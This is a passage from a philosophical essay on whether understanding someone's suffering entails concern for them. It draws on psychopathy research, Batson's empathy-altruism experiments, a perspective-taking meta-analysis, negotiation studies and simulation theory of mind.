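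## People who understand without caring, and people who care without understanding

Caligula and Ana's investigator are invented characters, so their inventors decide how much they understand. The real people most like them are probably those with psychopathy, a personality disorder whose features include callousness, grandiosity, impulsiveness and repeated antisocial behaviour. Deming, Dargis and colleagues (2020) write in *Psychopathy is associated with fear-specific reductions in neural activity during affective perspective-taking* that roughly a quarter of adult prisoners have it.

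Researchers who work in prisons usually measure psychopathy with a checklist of 20 items. An assessor interviews the prisoner, reads his file and scores each item 0, 1 or 2, so totals run from 0 to 40. One item is callousness or lack of empathy, so an assessor has often already judged a prisoner with a high total to be unconcerned about others. Researchers therefore can't use experiments on these prisoners to discover that psychopathic people tend to lack concern, but they can test how well such people understand others.

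The psychologist James Blair's description of psychopathy in the 1990s fits the investigator well. In his studies, as Denham reports them, most psychopaths read other people's minds about as well as anyone else but responded weakly to distress. Most people's palms sweat slightly when they see someone suffering, which changes how well the skin conducts electricity. This change was smaller in psychopathic prisoners. They could also state their community's moral rules without being guided by them. *Feeling, caring, knowing* (Jones, Happé and colleagues, 2010) compared boys with psychopathic tendencies and autistic boys. Deming and colleagues cite this work as evidence that callous children have weak affective empathy but normal mindreading.

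If Blair was right, people can understand others without being concerned for them, as defenders of the separation expect. Later research has raised doubts about whether the people Blair described read minds well and whether they respond weakly to distress.

### How well psychopathic people read others

*Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) combined 142 results from 42 studies with 7,463 participants. People with more psychopathic traits did worse at mindreading tasks. The size of the effect did not depend on whether participants were children or adults, or whether tasks were about beliefs or feelings. It was larger for traits such as callousness and manipulativeness than for impulsiveness and criminality. This difference fits poorly with the popular image of the cunning psychopath, since manipulative people presumably have the most use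 for mindreading.

Deming and colleagues gave a typical task to 94 men in two Wisconsin prisons. Each picture showed two people, for instance one consoling the other, with a shape covering one of the faces. The men chose which of two expressions belonged under the shape. They were right 73 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Men with higher psychopathy scores made more mistakes about fear, happiness and sadness. The researchers suggest that psychopathic people can follow what others believe but have trouble working out what they feel. An earlier study they cite found this pattern, but Song and colleagues found no such difference across the studies they pooled.

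Some studies find no deficit. In *The Influence of Psychopathy on Incarcerated Inmates' Cognitive Empathy*, prisoners matched words for mental states to photographs of eyes, and the correlation between their scores and their psychopathy checklist totals was 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero. *Reduced embodied simulation in psychopathy* also found no overall difference in performance, but it tested only 11 psychopathic prisoners and could easily have missed a small difference.

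Across the literature, Blair's contrast seems to be a difference of degree. The average deficit is about 0.40 standard deviations in affective empathy and 0.22 in mindreading. With a gap of 0.22, roughly four in ten of the more psychopathic group would still read minds better than the average person in the comparison group. These people matter more than the average deficit, because even a few callous people who understand others well would show that understanding can occur without concern.

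But the tests measure mindreading, which is much less than recognition. Choosing the word "anxious" to describe a pair of eyes is similar to what the clerk did with Ana's file. It doesn't show whether a prisoner could appreciate what the violin meant to Ana.

### How psychopathic people respond to pain

Questionnaires support the claim that psychopathic people share other people's feelings less. *Cold hearts and dark minds* pooled 11 studies and found a correlation of −0.35 between psychopathy and affective empathy. But questionnaires ask people to describe themselves, and a callous person may misjudge his own feelings or lie.

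Evidence from brain scans and similar measures is more complicated. Denham cites a study in which psychopaths resonated with others' distress about as strongly as the comparison group, in brain areas that handle bodily sensation and movement. She also cites the neuroscientist Jean Decety, who scanned prisoners while they looked at scenes of people in pain. According to *A Systematic Literature Review of Neuroimaging of Psychopathic Traits*, the psychopathic men showed weaker activity than others in two frontal regions, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, but stronger activity in the anterior insula. Denham associates the insula with resonance and the frontal regions with concern. Healio's *Psychopaths' brain activity indicated less concern for others' well-being* (2013) also linked the weaker frontal activity to reduced concern.

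On this reading, the men resonate with the pain but do not become concerned. They would then be close to a counterexample to Slote and Simmons, which would be a person who shares someone's distress and has no wish for it to end. But this reading depends on what the insula was doing, and the review of brain imaging lists the insula among the regions for mindreading. If mindreading was its role here, the men may have been thinking about the pain without sharing it. Even resonance is not enough for affective empathy, because a man can resonate with a feeling without knowing whose it is.

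Another of Decety's experiments gave a different result for the insula. For *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013) scanned 121 prisoners, 37 of whom scored at least 30 on the checklist. The men saw pictures of bodily injuries and imagined each injury happening to themselves or to someone else. When the highly psychopathic men imagined themselves in pain, the usual regions became active, including the insula. When they imagined another person in pain, the insula and amygdala responded less strongly in men who were more callous and manipulative.

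The highly psychopathic men also showed more activity in the ventral striatum, which has a role in reward, when they imagined someone else's pain. This doesn't prove that they enjoyed it, because the striatum has other functions too. The contrast between self and other is better evidence, because it also appeared in a very different group. In *Psychopathic callousness and perspective taking in pain processing*, researchers recorded electrical brain activity in 100 female students while they looked at pictures of injuries. The more callous students responded less when they imagined someone else in the picture, but not when they imagined themselves.

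### What changes when people receive instructions

Psychopathic people may be able to share others' feelings but seldom do so unprompted. Harma Meffert and colleagues showed 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 controls short films of emotional interactions between two hands, some of them painful, and also put them through similar interactions. When the participants simply watched the films, brain regions involved in experiencing such interactions firsthand were less active in the offenders than in the controls. When the researchers told everyone to feel with the people in the films, the difference shrank markedly. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* rightly treats such interpretations of the results as somewhat speculative, because the study's only evidence is brain activity.

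Drayton, Santos and Baskin-Sommers (2018), in *Psychopaths fail to automatically take the perspective of others*, gave prisoners a task in which a computer figure, or avatar, stands in a room with dots on the walls. Most people are slower to say how many dots they can see when the avatar would see a different number, as if they kept track of its view without meaning to. Psychopathic prisoners lacked this interference, and men who showed less of it tended to have more assault charges. But when asked to answer from the avatar's point of view, psychopathic prisoners did so accurately. Medical Xpress (2018) reports Baskin-Sommers's explanation that psychopaths consider other people's thoughts only when they have a goal that requires it.

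Drayton and colleagues suggest that this failure to take perspectives automatically may be a root of callousness. Callousness may also cause the failure, since people pay attention to those they care about, and a man who cares about nobody may not wonder what others think unless he wants something from them. This explains the assault charges equally well, but it explains the results of the dot task less well, because hardly anyone cares about a computer figure. Some psychologists also doubt that the task measures perspective-taking, since the avatar may only draw people's attention to one wall, as an arrow would.

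Keysers, Meffert and Gazzola (2014), in *Reply*, discuss evidence that autistic people, like psychopathic people, can respond relatively normally to others' experiences when instructed to, but respond less normally otherwise. Since autistic people are not callous as a group, this makes it harder to blame psychopathic people's callousness on a lack of spontaneous responses. Something else must explain it, and a lack of concern is the obvious candidate.

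### Nichols's concern mechanism

People could care about others with very little understanding if the philosopher Shaun Nichols is right about where concern comes from. He proposes that human beings have a "Concern Mechanism" that takes in a simple thought, such as *John is having a painful shock*, and produces a feeling that moves the thinker to help John. She has to realise that the distress is John's, but she does not have to imagine the shock from his side or know why he is having it, and her feeling need not resemble his. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also allows that a detached recognition of someone's need might be enough for sympathy.

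Some of Nichols's evidence comes from toddlers. Denham reports that children begin to help others between 12 and 18 months of age, but do not pass false-belief tests until between 32 and 48 months. In a typical test, a puppet puts chocolate in a drawer and leaves, someone moves the chocolate, and the child has to say where the puppet will look for it. A one-year-old who offers her own blanket to a crying uncle seems to want him to feel better, even though she still has a lot to learn about what comforts adults.

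The toddler is good evidence that concern doesn't require sophisticated mindreading, but weaker evidence that it doesn't require recognizing another person's distress, which has little to do with understanding false beliefs. She has often cried herself and may know quite well what crying is like.

Nichols also compared psychopaths with autistic people. He argued that psychopaths read minds well but lack concern, whereas autistic people have limited mindreading but still help others spontaneously. Some evidence supports this contrast. *Dissecting empathy* distinguished resonating with another person's feelings from taking her perspective without sharing them. *The relationship between psychopathy and autism* summarises a study by Lockwood and colleagues of 110 adults, aged 22 on average. Those with more psychopathic traits resonated less but were no worse at perspective-taking, while those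 with more autistic traits were worse at perspective-taking but resonated normally.

The participants were volunteers who rated their own traits, so the result may not apply to people with a diagnosis. The study also found that alexithymia, difficulty identifying and describing one's own feelings, contributed separately to weak resonance. Many autistic people have alexithymia and many do not, which is one reason to distrust general statements about autistic empathy.

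A deeper objection to Nichols's example is that the mindreading tests provide little evidence of how well autistic people understand one another, because mostly non-autistic researchers designed them, using mostly non-autistic faces and stories. In 2012 the autistic sociologist Damian Milton argued that when an autistic and a non-autistic person misunderstand each other, the failure is mutual, because they differ in how they experience the world and express themselves. He called this the double empathy problem. Psychologists had attributed such misunderstandings to the autistic person alone. Experimental tests of Milton's idea have had mixed results, but the objection to the older research still has force.

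If Milton is right, the autistic people in Nichols's example may understand more than he supposed, which weakens his evidence. But the double empathy problem also provides new examples of concern without understanding. Suppose an autistic man goes silent in a crowded restaurant, and his non-autistic sister wrongly thinks he is bored with her. When he tells her that the noise hurts, she takes him outside at once. She still can't imagine how a clatter of plates could hurt anyone, but to be concerned for him she only needs to think that he is suffering.

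### Denham's doubts about a separate mechanism

Denham thinks Nichols's evidence fits equally well with her own view, that concern develops out of resonance, or sharing another's feeling. She gives three reasons to prefer her view. First, she argues that evolution rarely produces two mechanisms for the same job without a reason, and someone who shares another person's pain is already averse to it and attending to that person. Second, the order in which the capacities appear seems to favour her view. Babies resonate with others first, then become able to treat a feeling as someone else's, and later show concern. The brain regions she associates with resonance also evolved earlier than those she associates with concern. Third, concern requires abilities that children acquire gradually, such as distinguishing themselves from other people and realising that they can change how others feel. She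 thinks resonance probably becomes concern as these abilities develop.

The argument from evolution seems the weakest. Sharing John's pain can make a person want to leave the room, so a mechanism that reliably directed her towards helping him would not be redundant. The order of development doesn't show that one ability grows out of another, since children crawl before they talk but talking doesn't grow out of crawling. The gradual appearance of other abilities fits Nichols's account too, because a child can't have the thought that *John* is in pain until she can tell him apart from herself. Still, Denham's account has the advantage of explaining why concern often feels so urgent, which a mechanism working from a bare thought would not explain.

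### People who help without feeling anything

Whatever its origins, concern can evidently continue after the shared feeling has gone. Denham gives the example of an overworked nurse with compassion fatigue, in which people who see misery every day stop responding to it emotionally. She no longer shares any of her patients' feelings, and may even find some of them irritating or revolting, but her commitment to looking after them keeps her going. Denham sees no reason to deny that the nurse's ultimate goal is to relieve their suffering, and concludes that people can act for another's good without feeling empathy at the time.

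Some nurses who no longer share their patients' feelings act only from duty or for their wages. But a nurse who rings the ward on her day off to ask whether a patient's fever has come down is probably still concerned for him. She shows concern without affective empathy, but she doesn't lack understanding. After twenty years on the ward, she may know better than anyone what a bad night is like for her patients.

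In *Feeling for others*, Maibom argues from cases of frontal lobe damage that people who cannot feel empathy or sympathy at all can still be motivated not to harm others. They may fear getting hurt in return, for example, or be reluctant to add to a cycle of violence. She also notes that people feel obliged not to harm themselves, and that this hardly depends on sympathising with themselves.

Such patients would show that people can behave decently without either attitude, but not that people can feel concern without understanding, since Maibom describes the patients as lacking sympathy too. Her argument also depends on the feelings being absent, not just weak. *Empathy in Adults with Acquired Brain Injury* pooled studies of brain injuries in general and found that injured people rated their empathic concern 0.38 of a standard deviation lower than other people rated theirs, and their cognitive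 empathy 0.68 lower. These self-reported losses are moderate, though some individuals will have lost far more.

### Whether children need empathy to become moral

The nurse and the frontal patients may have developed their concern for others through empathy in childhood, a possibility Denham takes seriously. On a common account of moral development, which resembles Slote's, a child who often feels the distress she has caused comes to dislike the thought of hurting people. By the end of adolescence this aversion is settled, and she no longer needs to feel others' pain to be averse to hurting them. A child who never felt the distress would not acquire the aversion, which would explain why the psychopath lacks it.

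Comparing autism with psychopathy gives weaker support than it seems to for the view that morality depends on affective empathy and not on mindreading. The argument is that many autistic people find mindreading hard but behave morally, while psychopaths read minds well enough but don't behave morally. Later research has complicated this picture of both conditions. If Decety's work shows that psychopaths resonate with other people's pain, then something other than a lack of resonance must explain their behavior.

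Maibom suggests instead that a dulled sense of fear and a high tolerance for pain cause both the psychopath's lack of empathy and his moral failings. A child who is hardly ever afraid may not learn much from being scolded, and may not see why other people mind being frightened. The experiments in which people imagined injuries count a little against the claim about pain, because highly psychopathic men responded normally when they imagined injuries to themselves. The experiments don't count against the claim about fear, which fits the trouble Deming's prisoners had recognising fear.

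Denham finds the evidence from psychopathy inconclusive and hopes for more from research on attachment, the bond between an infant and the person who looks after her. In work she cites, the more closely mothers and babies matched each other's moods in the first year, the more empathic the children were at six and sixteen. This suggests that early matching helps empathy develop, but parents who are good at matching moods may also pass on their temperament, so the matching may not be the cause. If it is, the nurse's concern would have grown out of empathy she no longer feels.

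### What would count against the ideal standard

Someone who thinks that *full* understanding rules out indifference can accept all of these results. A man who picks the right expression for a covered face has shown only that he can read faces. A psychopathic offender who shares a feeling while a researcher tells him to may stop when the instruction ends. The psychopath's understanding of suffering may therefore be incomplete in the way the ideal standard predicts.

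This is a fair reply to the studies so far, but it is circular if the only sign of incomplete understanding is a lack of concern. Defenders of the ideal need to say in advance what complete understanding involves, without mentioning concern or help, so that an experiment could test their claim.

Suppose callous prisoners listen to a woman with severe burns describe her nights, and then tell her what they think those nights are like. She judges that some of them understand as well as her sister does. These men also feel something close to her distress, according to their own reports and bodily measures, and the feeling lasts while they decide what to do. Each man can press a button that will give her relief. He loses nothing by pressing it, and nobody is watching. He can also press a second button that ends his own discomfort and does nothing for her.

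If these men chose to relieve her no more often than men who had heard only that a stranger was in pain, and showed no other sign of wanting her pain to stop, the ideal standard would be hard to defend. A defender could no longer say that a stronger motive had outweighed the wish to help, because helping would require no sacrifice. If they chose to relieve her much more often, the result would support a connection between understanding and concern. The prisoners in the psychopathy experiments described above had no one to help.

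This test applies to Gularte's version of the standard but not to Atiq's, because Gularte's version allows that people may sometimes come close to sharing another's suffering. Atiq's version requires an acquaintance with her pain that neither a prisoner nor the kindest nurse could have, so the psychopath's indifference is no evidence for it.

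## Whether taking someone's perspective increases concern: the experiments

Since the 1970s, social psychologists have run experiments in which they change how participants, mostly students, think about a person who needs help, and then give them a chance to help her. These experiments bear on two causal claims. The first is that imagining how a person feels makes people more concerned for her, and the second is that this concern makes them want to help her for her own sake.

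### Batson's basic experiment

In 1982 Miho Toi and Daniel Batson played students what seemed to be a recorded radio interview about a student named Carol, who had broken both legs in a car accident. She had fallen far behind with her work and might have to drop out. Before listening, some students read instructions to imagine how Carol felt about what had happened. Others read instructions to stay objective and not get caught up in imagining what she had been through. Afterwards both groups had a chance to help her catch up.

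The experimenters also varied how hard it would be to forget Carol. Some students learned that she would study at home, so they would never have to see her. Others learned that she would soon return to their class in a wheelchair. Students who only wanted to stop feeling bad about Carol could do so by going home, but not if they were going to see her in class the next week.

Students who had tried to stay objective helped Carol much less often when they would not see her again, while students who had imagined her feelings helped about equally often whether or not they would see her. Batson and other colleagues had found the same pattern a year earlier, when participants watched a young woman apparently receiving electric shocks. Some participants could leave early, and others had to keep watching.

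In *Evidence for Altruism*, Batson and Shaw (1991) explain the reasoning with a story about two colleagues. Suzie loves music, and one morning she is unusually attentive to Frank, who has money. Frank can't tell whether she likes him or wants him to take her to a concert. At lunchtime two tickets arrive from her father, and she walks past Frank to invite John. People who want something only as a means to an end will drop it once they can reach that end without it. Similarly, students who wanted only their own relief would not help Carol if they could get relief by leaving.

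Batson concludes that concern for someone in need produces a motive whose ultimate goal is that person's welfare. He calls this the empathy-altruism hypothesis. Helping Carol may well have made the students feel good, but that pleasure need not have been their goal. Batson and Shaw point out that people are usually pleased to get what they want, whatever it is.

### Selfish motives that leaving would not satisfy

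A student who goes home without helping Carol can still feel guilty. Students may have helped to avoid that guilt, or to enjoy thinking of themselves as kind, and perhaps imagining Carol's feelings made these motives stronger. Later experiments tried to exclude such explanations one at a time.

Concerned people might help because they look forward to the joy of seeing someone recover. To test this, Batson's group told some participants that they would hear how the person got on, and told others that they would not. People who wanted the joy should have helped less when they expected no news, but three experiments did not find the predicted pattern. In another study, participants named the ink colours of words, which takes longer when a word relates to something they are already thinking about. The words related to reward, punishment or the victim, and the results did not support the idea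 that concerned people were thinking about praise or guilt.

An experiment by Mark Sibicky and colleagues, which Batson describes, may be the most persuasive of these tests. Help would benefit the person immediately, but half the participants learned that it might harm her later. Among these participants, those led to feel concern helped less than the others. Someone who mainly wanted to feel like a helper would have had no reason to help less.

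Some helping evidently serves the helper. Robert Cialdini and colleagues found in 1973 that people who had caused or witnessed harm were less helpful after receiving money or praise, which suggests that people in this situation help to improve their own mood. Batson doesn't deny this, since he claims only that altruistic motives exist alongside selfish ones. He regards his conclusion as provisional because nobody can be sure of having tested every selfish explanation.

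Frans de Waal raised a different doubt in his comments on Batson's essay. He thinks empathy makes other people's situations partly our own, so it matters less whether a motive is directed at ourselves or at them. Batson and Shaw's definitions do assume that the helper sees herself and the other person as distinct. But the students presumably knew that the broken legs were Carol's, and someone who feels Carol's trouble as partly her own can still want Carol to graduate.

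Imagining Carol's feelings may help students understand her better as well as make them care about her more. So even if their motive was altruistic, the experiment can't show whether they helped out of concern alone or partly because they understood her situation.

### Cooperating with someone who has already defected

Batson also studied concern in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose two players have £5 each. Each can keep her money or send it to the other, and the experimenter doubles any money sent. If both send their money, each finishes with £10, and if both keep it, each finishes with £5. But a player who keeps her money and receives the other's finishes with £15.

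Batson and Moran (1999), in *Empathy-induced altruism in a prisoner's dilemma*, had 60 female students play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and found that concern for the other player increased cooperation. They remarked that psychologists had published more than 2,000 studies of the game by the early 1990s without testing this fairly obvious prediction.

A player may cooperate in the hope that the other player will too. In *Empathy-induced altruism in a prisoner's dilemma II*, Batson and Ahmad (2001) removed that hope by telling 60 women that the other player had already defected. In the example with £5, a woman in this position would have £5 if she kept her money and nothing if she sent it. The experimenters had led some of the women to feel for the other player. Of these women, 45 per cent cooperated, compared with 5 per cent of the rest.

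This is a large difference, and the women could not have expected repayment because they played only one round. They might still have cooperated in order to think well of themselves, so the result doesn't exclude every selfish motive. More than half of the women who had been led to feel for the other player still defected. Some of them may have wished her well but wanted the winnings more. Because they had only two options, their choices can't distinguish them from women who felt no such wish.

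### Whether imagining raises concern or staying objective lowers it

Toi and Batson compared students who imagined Carol's feelings with students who tried to stay objective. The groups' concern could have differed because imagining her feelings raised it, because trying to be objective lowered it, or for both reasons. To find out, researchers need a third group that simply listens.

In 2019 William McAuliffe, Michael McCullough and colleagues published a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many experiments, to settle this. They took 177 comparisons between pairs of instructions from 85 papers. In each experiment, participants learned about a real or apparently real person in distress and then rated how compassionate, tender or sympathetic they felt. The table gives the average differences in these ratings, measured in standard deviations, before any correction for unpublished results.

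| Instructions compared | Number of comparisons | Increase in concern with the first |
|---|---|---|
| Imagine her feelings, or stay objective | 107 | 0.68 |
| Imagine yourself in her place, or stay objective | 17 | 0.56 |
| No instructions, or stay objective | 13 | 0.45 |
| Imagine her feelings, or imagine yourself in her place | 19 | 0.12 |
| Imagine her feelings, or no instructions | 18 | 0.08 |

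People who imagined someone's feelings were hardly more concerned than people who received no instructions, and the difference of 0.08 was not statistically significant. Nine methods of estimating the difference, most of which correct for publication bias, gave results from 0.03 to 0.10. The well-known effect of imagining someone's feelings seems to arise mostly because people in the comparison group tried to be objective, which reduced their concern.

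The figure of 0.68 is less certain. Some corrections left it almost unchanged, but the most severe reduced it to 0.05, and the original studies reported significant results more often than studies of their size should have. McAuliffe and colleagues think the true difference is probably moderate, because people without instructions are clearly more concerned than people who try to stay objective.

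McCullough's blog post offers two interpretations of the findings. The gloomy one is that psychologists have spent half a century trying to increase empathy with instructions that don't increase it. The cheerful one is that people already take a suffering person's perspective without prompting, so the instructions add little. A preregistered experiment by McAuliffe and others gives the cheerful interpretation some support. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants without instructions rated their concern at 5.67 on average, and even those who tried to stay objective averaged 5.07.

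Batson's argument about motives largely holds, because he needed only that one group feel more concern than the other, and it did, whatever the cause. But the students who imagined Carol's feelings probably responded much as anyone would, while those who tried to be detached responded unusually.

It is less clear why trying to stay objective lowers concern. The usual instructions ask participants not to imagine what the person has been through, and also to remain detached. If concern falls because they stop imagining, then imagining is a cause of concern, and most people already do it without being asked. If it falls because they were told to be detached, they may just be complying with a request to feel less, or to report less. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by giving some listeners a task that keeps them too busy to imagine anything, without asking them to be detached.

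The meta-analysis also bears on Batson's distinction between imagining how another person feels and imagining how one would feel in her place. Eric Stocks, a psychologist who commented on Batson's essay, says that people who imagine themselves in a victim's place tend to catch a version of her emotion. If the emotion is unpleasant, he says, they will help her only when they have no easier way to get rid of it. The table shows almost no difference between the two kinds of imagining, but it covers only concern. People who imagine themselves in Carol's place could feel as much concern as people who imagine her feelings, and also more personal distress.

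These instructions take a minute to read, and participants have little reason to try hard. Ana's friend was already very concerned for her, so reading such instructions probably wouldn't increase that concern, but it might help the friend understand why Ana sees teaching as a loss. The meta-analysis doesn't measure that kind of change, because it covers only what participants said about their own feelings.

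### What perspective-taking does in a negotiation

People who imagine an opponent's point of view usually want something from him. In *Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent*, Galinsky, Maddux and colleagues (2008) had business students bargain over the sale of a petrol station. The buyer's maximum price was below the seller's minimum, so they could not agree on price alone. But the seller would need a job after a long sailing trip he was planning, and the buyer needed managers. Pairs who discovered this could agree on a lower price and a job for the seller when he returned.

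The experimenters told some buyers to imagine what the seller was thinking and what his interests were, others to imagine what he was feeling, and the rest to concentrate on their own role. Pairs reached a deal 76 per cent of the time when the buyer imagined the seller's thoughts, 54 per cent when the buyer imagined the seller's feelings, and 39 per cent when the buyer did neither. The gap between 76 and 39 is statistically significant, but the gap between 76 and 54 is not.

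In another experiment, recruiters and job candidates earned points by bargaining over matters such as salary, bonus and holidays. These are the average scores.

| What the recruiter did | Recruiter's points | Candidate's points |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined the candidate's thoughts | 6,220 | 5,930 |
| Imagined the candidate's feelings | 5,092 | 6,619 |
| Concentrated on the recruiter's own role | 5,515 | 5,446 |

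Recruiters who imagined the candidate's thoughts did significantly better for themselves than recruiters who concentrated on their own role. Recruiters who imagined the candidate's feelings did worse than those who concentrated on their own role, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Galinsky and colleagues call imagining the opponent's feelings "empathy" and describe empathy as an emotional connection that people sometimes label compassion. But neither set of instructions asked anyone to care about the opponent, so the experiments compare two kinds of perspective-taking, one about thoughts and one about feelings. The researchers measured concern only in an earlier study of the same petrol station negotiation, using a questionnaire about how sorry people tend to feel for others. Pairs who scored higher on perspective-taking were more likely to reach a deal, but concern made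 no significant difference.

So the gains came from working out what the other side thought and wanted, as Ana's investigator did. The candidates also gained, because some terms mattered more to one side than to the other, and a recruiter who saw this could trade them. The investigator had little to trade, since Ana lost every pound he kept from her.

Sellers rated their treatment highest, at 6.3 out of 7, when the buyer had imagined their feelings. They rated it 5.7 when the buyer had imagined their thoughts and 5.0 when the buyer had done neither. This fits Bailey's view that people want others to enter into their feelings, although the sellers may only have noticed better manners.

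Considering a competitor's perspective can make people act more selfishly. In 2006 Nicholas Epley, Eugene Caruso and Max Bazerman found that people who considered their rivals' point of view judged a smaller share to be fair for themselves, but then took more. The researchers thought that these people expected their rivals to be selfish and acted selfishly in response.

### Training compassion and perspective-taking separately

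A few minutes of imagining may be too little to change anyone. The ReSource project, led by the neuroscientist Tania Singer in Germany, trained several hundred adults over many months. In one three-month module, participants used meditation and conversations with a partner to practise compassion, gratitude and accepting difficult emotions. In another, they practised observing their own thoughts and taking other people's perspectives.

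Participants watched short films of people talking about events in their lives, some of them distressing. They rated how much compassion they felt and answered questions about what the speaker was thinking. Their compassion increased most after the compassion module, while their answers about the speaker's thoughts improved after the perspective module. The compassion module also made participants behave more generously, but the perspective module had no comparable effect.

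These results suggest that practice at understanding people doesn't automatically make anyone kinder. The evidence about compassion is weaker than the evidence about understanding, because someone who has practised compassion for three months may expect to feel more of it and so rate herself higher. Such an expectation couldn't improve her answers about a speaker's thoughts. The perspective module was also mainly about thoughts, so it doesn't show what would happen if people became better at appreciating how bad suffering is for the person who suffers.

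### Zaki on choosing when to empathise

The researchers in the Carol experiments decided which participants would imagine her feelings, but in ordinary life people largely decide for themselves whether to imagine someone's feelings. Zaki (2014) argues in *Empathy: A Motivated Account* that people's motives explain why empathy can seem both automatic and inconsistent. For example, onlookers flinch when a tightrope walker wobbles, but football fans may feel nothing for an injured player on the opposing team.

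Zaki says that people avoid empathy when it would be painful, when it might cost them money, or when it would interfere with competing. They seek it when they expect to enjoy it, when they want to be close to someone, or when they want to look good. They can act on these motives by choosing which situations to enter, what to pay attention to, and how to interpret what they see. A man who doesn't want to feel sorry for a beggar may cross the street, look at his phone, or tell himself that the beggar is probably faking.

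Empathy also takes effort. In *Empathy is hard work*, Cameron, Hutcherson and colleagues repeatedly let participants choose between a task that involved empathising and one that did not. Across 11 studies with 1,204 people, they found a robust preference for avoiding empathy. This can be compatible with McAuliffe's conclusion that people empathise with sufferers by default, because the participants in his meta-analysis had already agreed to listen. People may avoid hearing about Carol because they expect to care once they have heard.

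If people choose whose perspective to take, concern may come before understanding. For example, Ana's desk partner may imagine how Ana feels because she is fond of her. In questionnaires, people who say they often take others' perspectives also report much more concern, with a correlation of 0.66 in one recent analysis. This could be because imagining people makes us care about them, because caring makes us imagine them, or because some people like to describe themselves as nice. Zaki's account doesn't require concern to come first, since a salesman may imagine a customer's feelings only because he wants her to like him.

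Batson's account of concern likewise starts from valuing the other person's welfare. In a 2005 experiment he reports, female students read about a volunteer helping Kayla with exercises after a badly broken leg. In different versions, Kayla was a student of 20, a child of 3, an adult dog or a puppy. The readers rated the student most similar to themselves but felt the least concern for her. On a scale from 1 to 7, average concern was 4.25 for the student, 5.42 for the child, 5.22 for the dog and 4.84 for the puppy. Batson suggests that concern for strangers grows out of parents' care for their young.

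### What a causal link could say about a conceptual one

Defenders of the separation between understanding and concern point out that if fully understanding someone included concern for her, it could not cause that concern. Being widowed, for example, does not cause a woman to have been married, and nobody runs an experiment to find out whether widows have been married.

If the instructions to imagine had raised concern a great deal, both sides could have explained it. Defenders of the separation already allow that one attitude often produces another. Slote and Simmons would have said that participants who shared Carol's distress thereby wished for her relief. Both sides can also explain why the instructions added so little. If most people already understand a sufferer fairly well when they hear her story, instructions that add no understanding should add no concern, even if understanding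 and concern are inseparable.

To count against a conceptual link, an experiment would have to show that people came to understand someone's suffering better while their concern for her stayed the same. The negotiation experiments come fairly close, since buyers who imagined the seller's thoughts probably did understand him better. But they came to understand his plan to go sailing rather than any suffering, and the experimenters did not measure whether they became more concerned for him. Someone who says that only *full* understanding brings concern could also discount an experiment that met the condition, for the same reason that they could discount the studies of psychopathy.

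Experiments can still make one explanation of concern more plausible than another. The women who read about Kayla could presumably imagine a student's months of rehabilitation in more detail than a dog's, yet they were more concerned for the dog. If concern came mainly from understanding, the opposite result would have been more likely. Someone who thinks that understanding brings concern could reply that the women recognised something important, that the dog was in pain and could not know it would get better.

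## Whether a mind or a machine can represent a person's goals without concern

People who hear about a stranger's broken legs probably care about her a little already, so experiments on them can't easily show what effect understanding has by itself. Someone who designs a mathematical model or a machine can separate understanding from concern by giving it a representation of a person's goals and then deciding how it uses that representation.

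Suppose Ana is standing in the corridor of a rehabilitation hospital, between a music room and a hand clinic. She steps towards the music room, and an observer concludes that she wants to play. This is a very simple form of mindreading. Recognition requires much more, but nobody could appreciate why playing matters to Ana without representing that she wants to play. If representing a goal already brought concern with it, nobody could understand her without also being concerned for her.

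### Inferring a goal and simulating one

Philosophers have two main accounts of what the observer does. On the theory account, she applies a general theory, which she has probably never put into words, that people do what they believe will get them what they want. People who want to play go where they believe the instruments are, so Ana probably wants to play. On the simulation account, which Robert Gordon and Jane Heal proposed in 1986 and Alvin Goldman soon took up, the observer doesn't need a theory. She imagines wanting to play and standing where Ana stands, feeds these pretend states into her own decision-making, and finds that she would step the same way (*Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997).

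Daniel Dennett objected that simulation turns into theorising. *Simulation Theory* reports his example of someone who pretends to be a suspension bridge and wonders what she will do when the wind blows. Her answer would presumably depend on what she knew about bridges. The objection works for bridges, but Ana makes decisions in much the same way as the observer does, so the observer can use her own decision-making as a stand-in for Ana's without knowing how it works.

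Gordon (2025), in *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, describes simulation as a kind of inverse planning, which means working back from an action to the goal that probably produced it. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum, who developed the idea, thought people do this by inverting a theory of how others plan. Gordon thinks the brain reuses its own planning system, because storing a theory of systems like itself would be wasteful. Baker and his colleagues accept that a simulation account would fit their data equally well.

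Neither account includes concern. This is unsurprising on the theory account, since predicting something doesn't require concern for it, as when a sailor predicts the tides. The simulation account seems to offer more support for the view that understanding brings concern, because the observer's own mind contains something like Ana's desire. Aboulafia notes in *Through the Eyes of Mad Men* that Goldman and Gordon have both suggested that the simulation account has implications for ethics.

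### Whether a pretended desire moves anyone

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frank wants a beer and believes he can buy one at the Central Café, so he decides to go in, and does. Someone at home can pretend to have the same desire and belief, and run her decision-making "off-line", or disconnected from action. She then reaches a pretended decision to enter the café without acting on it. *Adam Smith's concept of sympathy and its contemporary interpretations* quotes the philosopher Gregory Currie, who says that when he simulates someone, he simply notes what he imagined believing, wanting or deciding, and attributes it to the other person.

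The disconnection may be imperfect. Heal considered the possibility that people have separate mechanisms for real and imagined decisions. Currie and Ian Ravenscroft think a single mechanism is more likely, partly because people's real beliefs and desires influence the decisions they imagine. Pretended desires might also influence real ones. Gordon cites evidence that watching another person's movement interferes with one's own, and more so when the movement has a visible goal. He infers that the brain uses the same resources at the same time to plan its own actions and interpret other people's.

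Even if pretended desires influence real ones, they don't necessarily produce concern. Suppose imagining Frank's thirst makes the observer thirsty. Frank's desire is that *I* should have a beer, so an observer who takes on that desire will want a beer for herself. If the café has only one bottle left, she will then be competing with Frank for it. To be concerned for Frank, she would have to want *him* to have the beer.

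Philosophers also dispute whether people can have imagined desires the way they can have visual images. If they can't, the observer only imagines *that* she wants a beer, which seems even less likely to move her.

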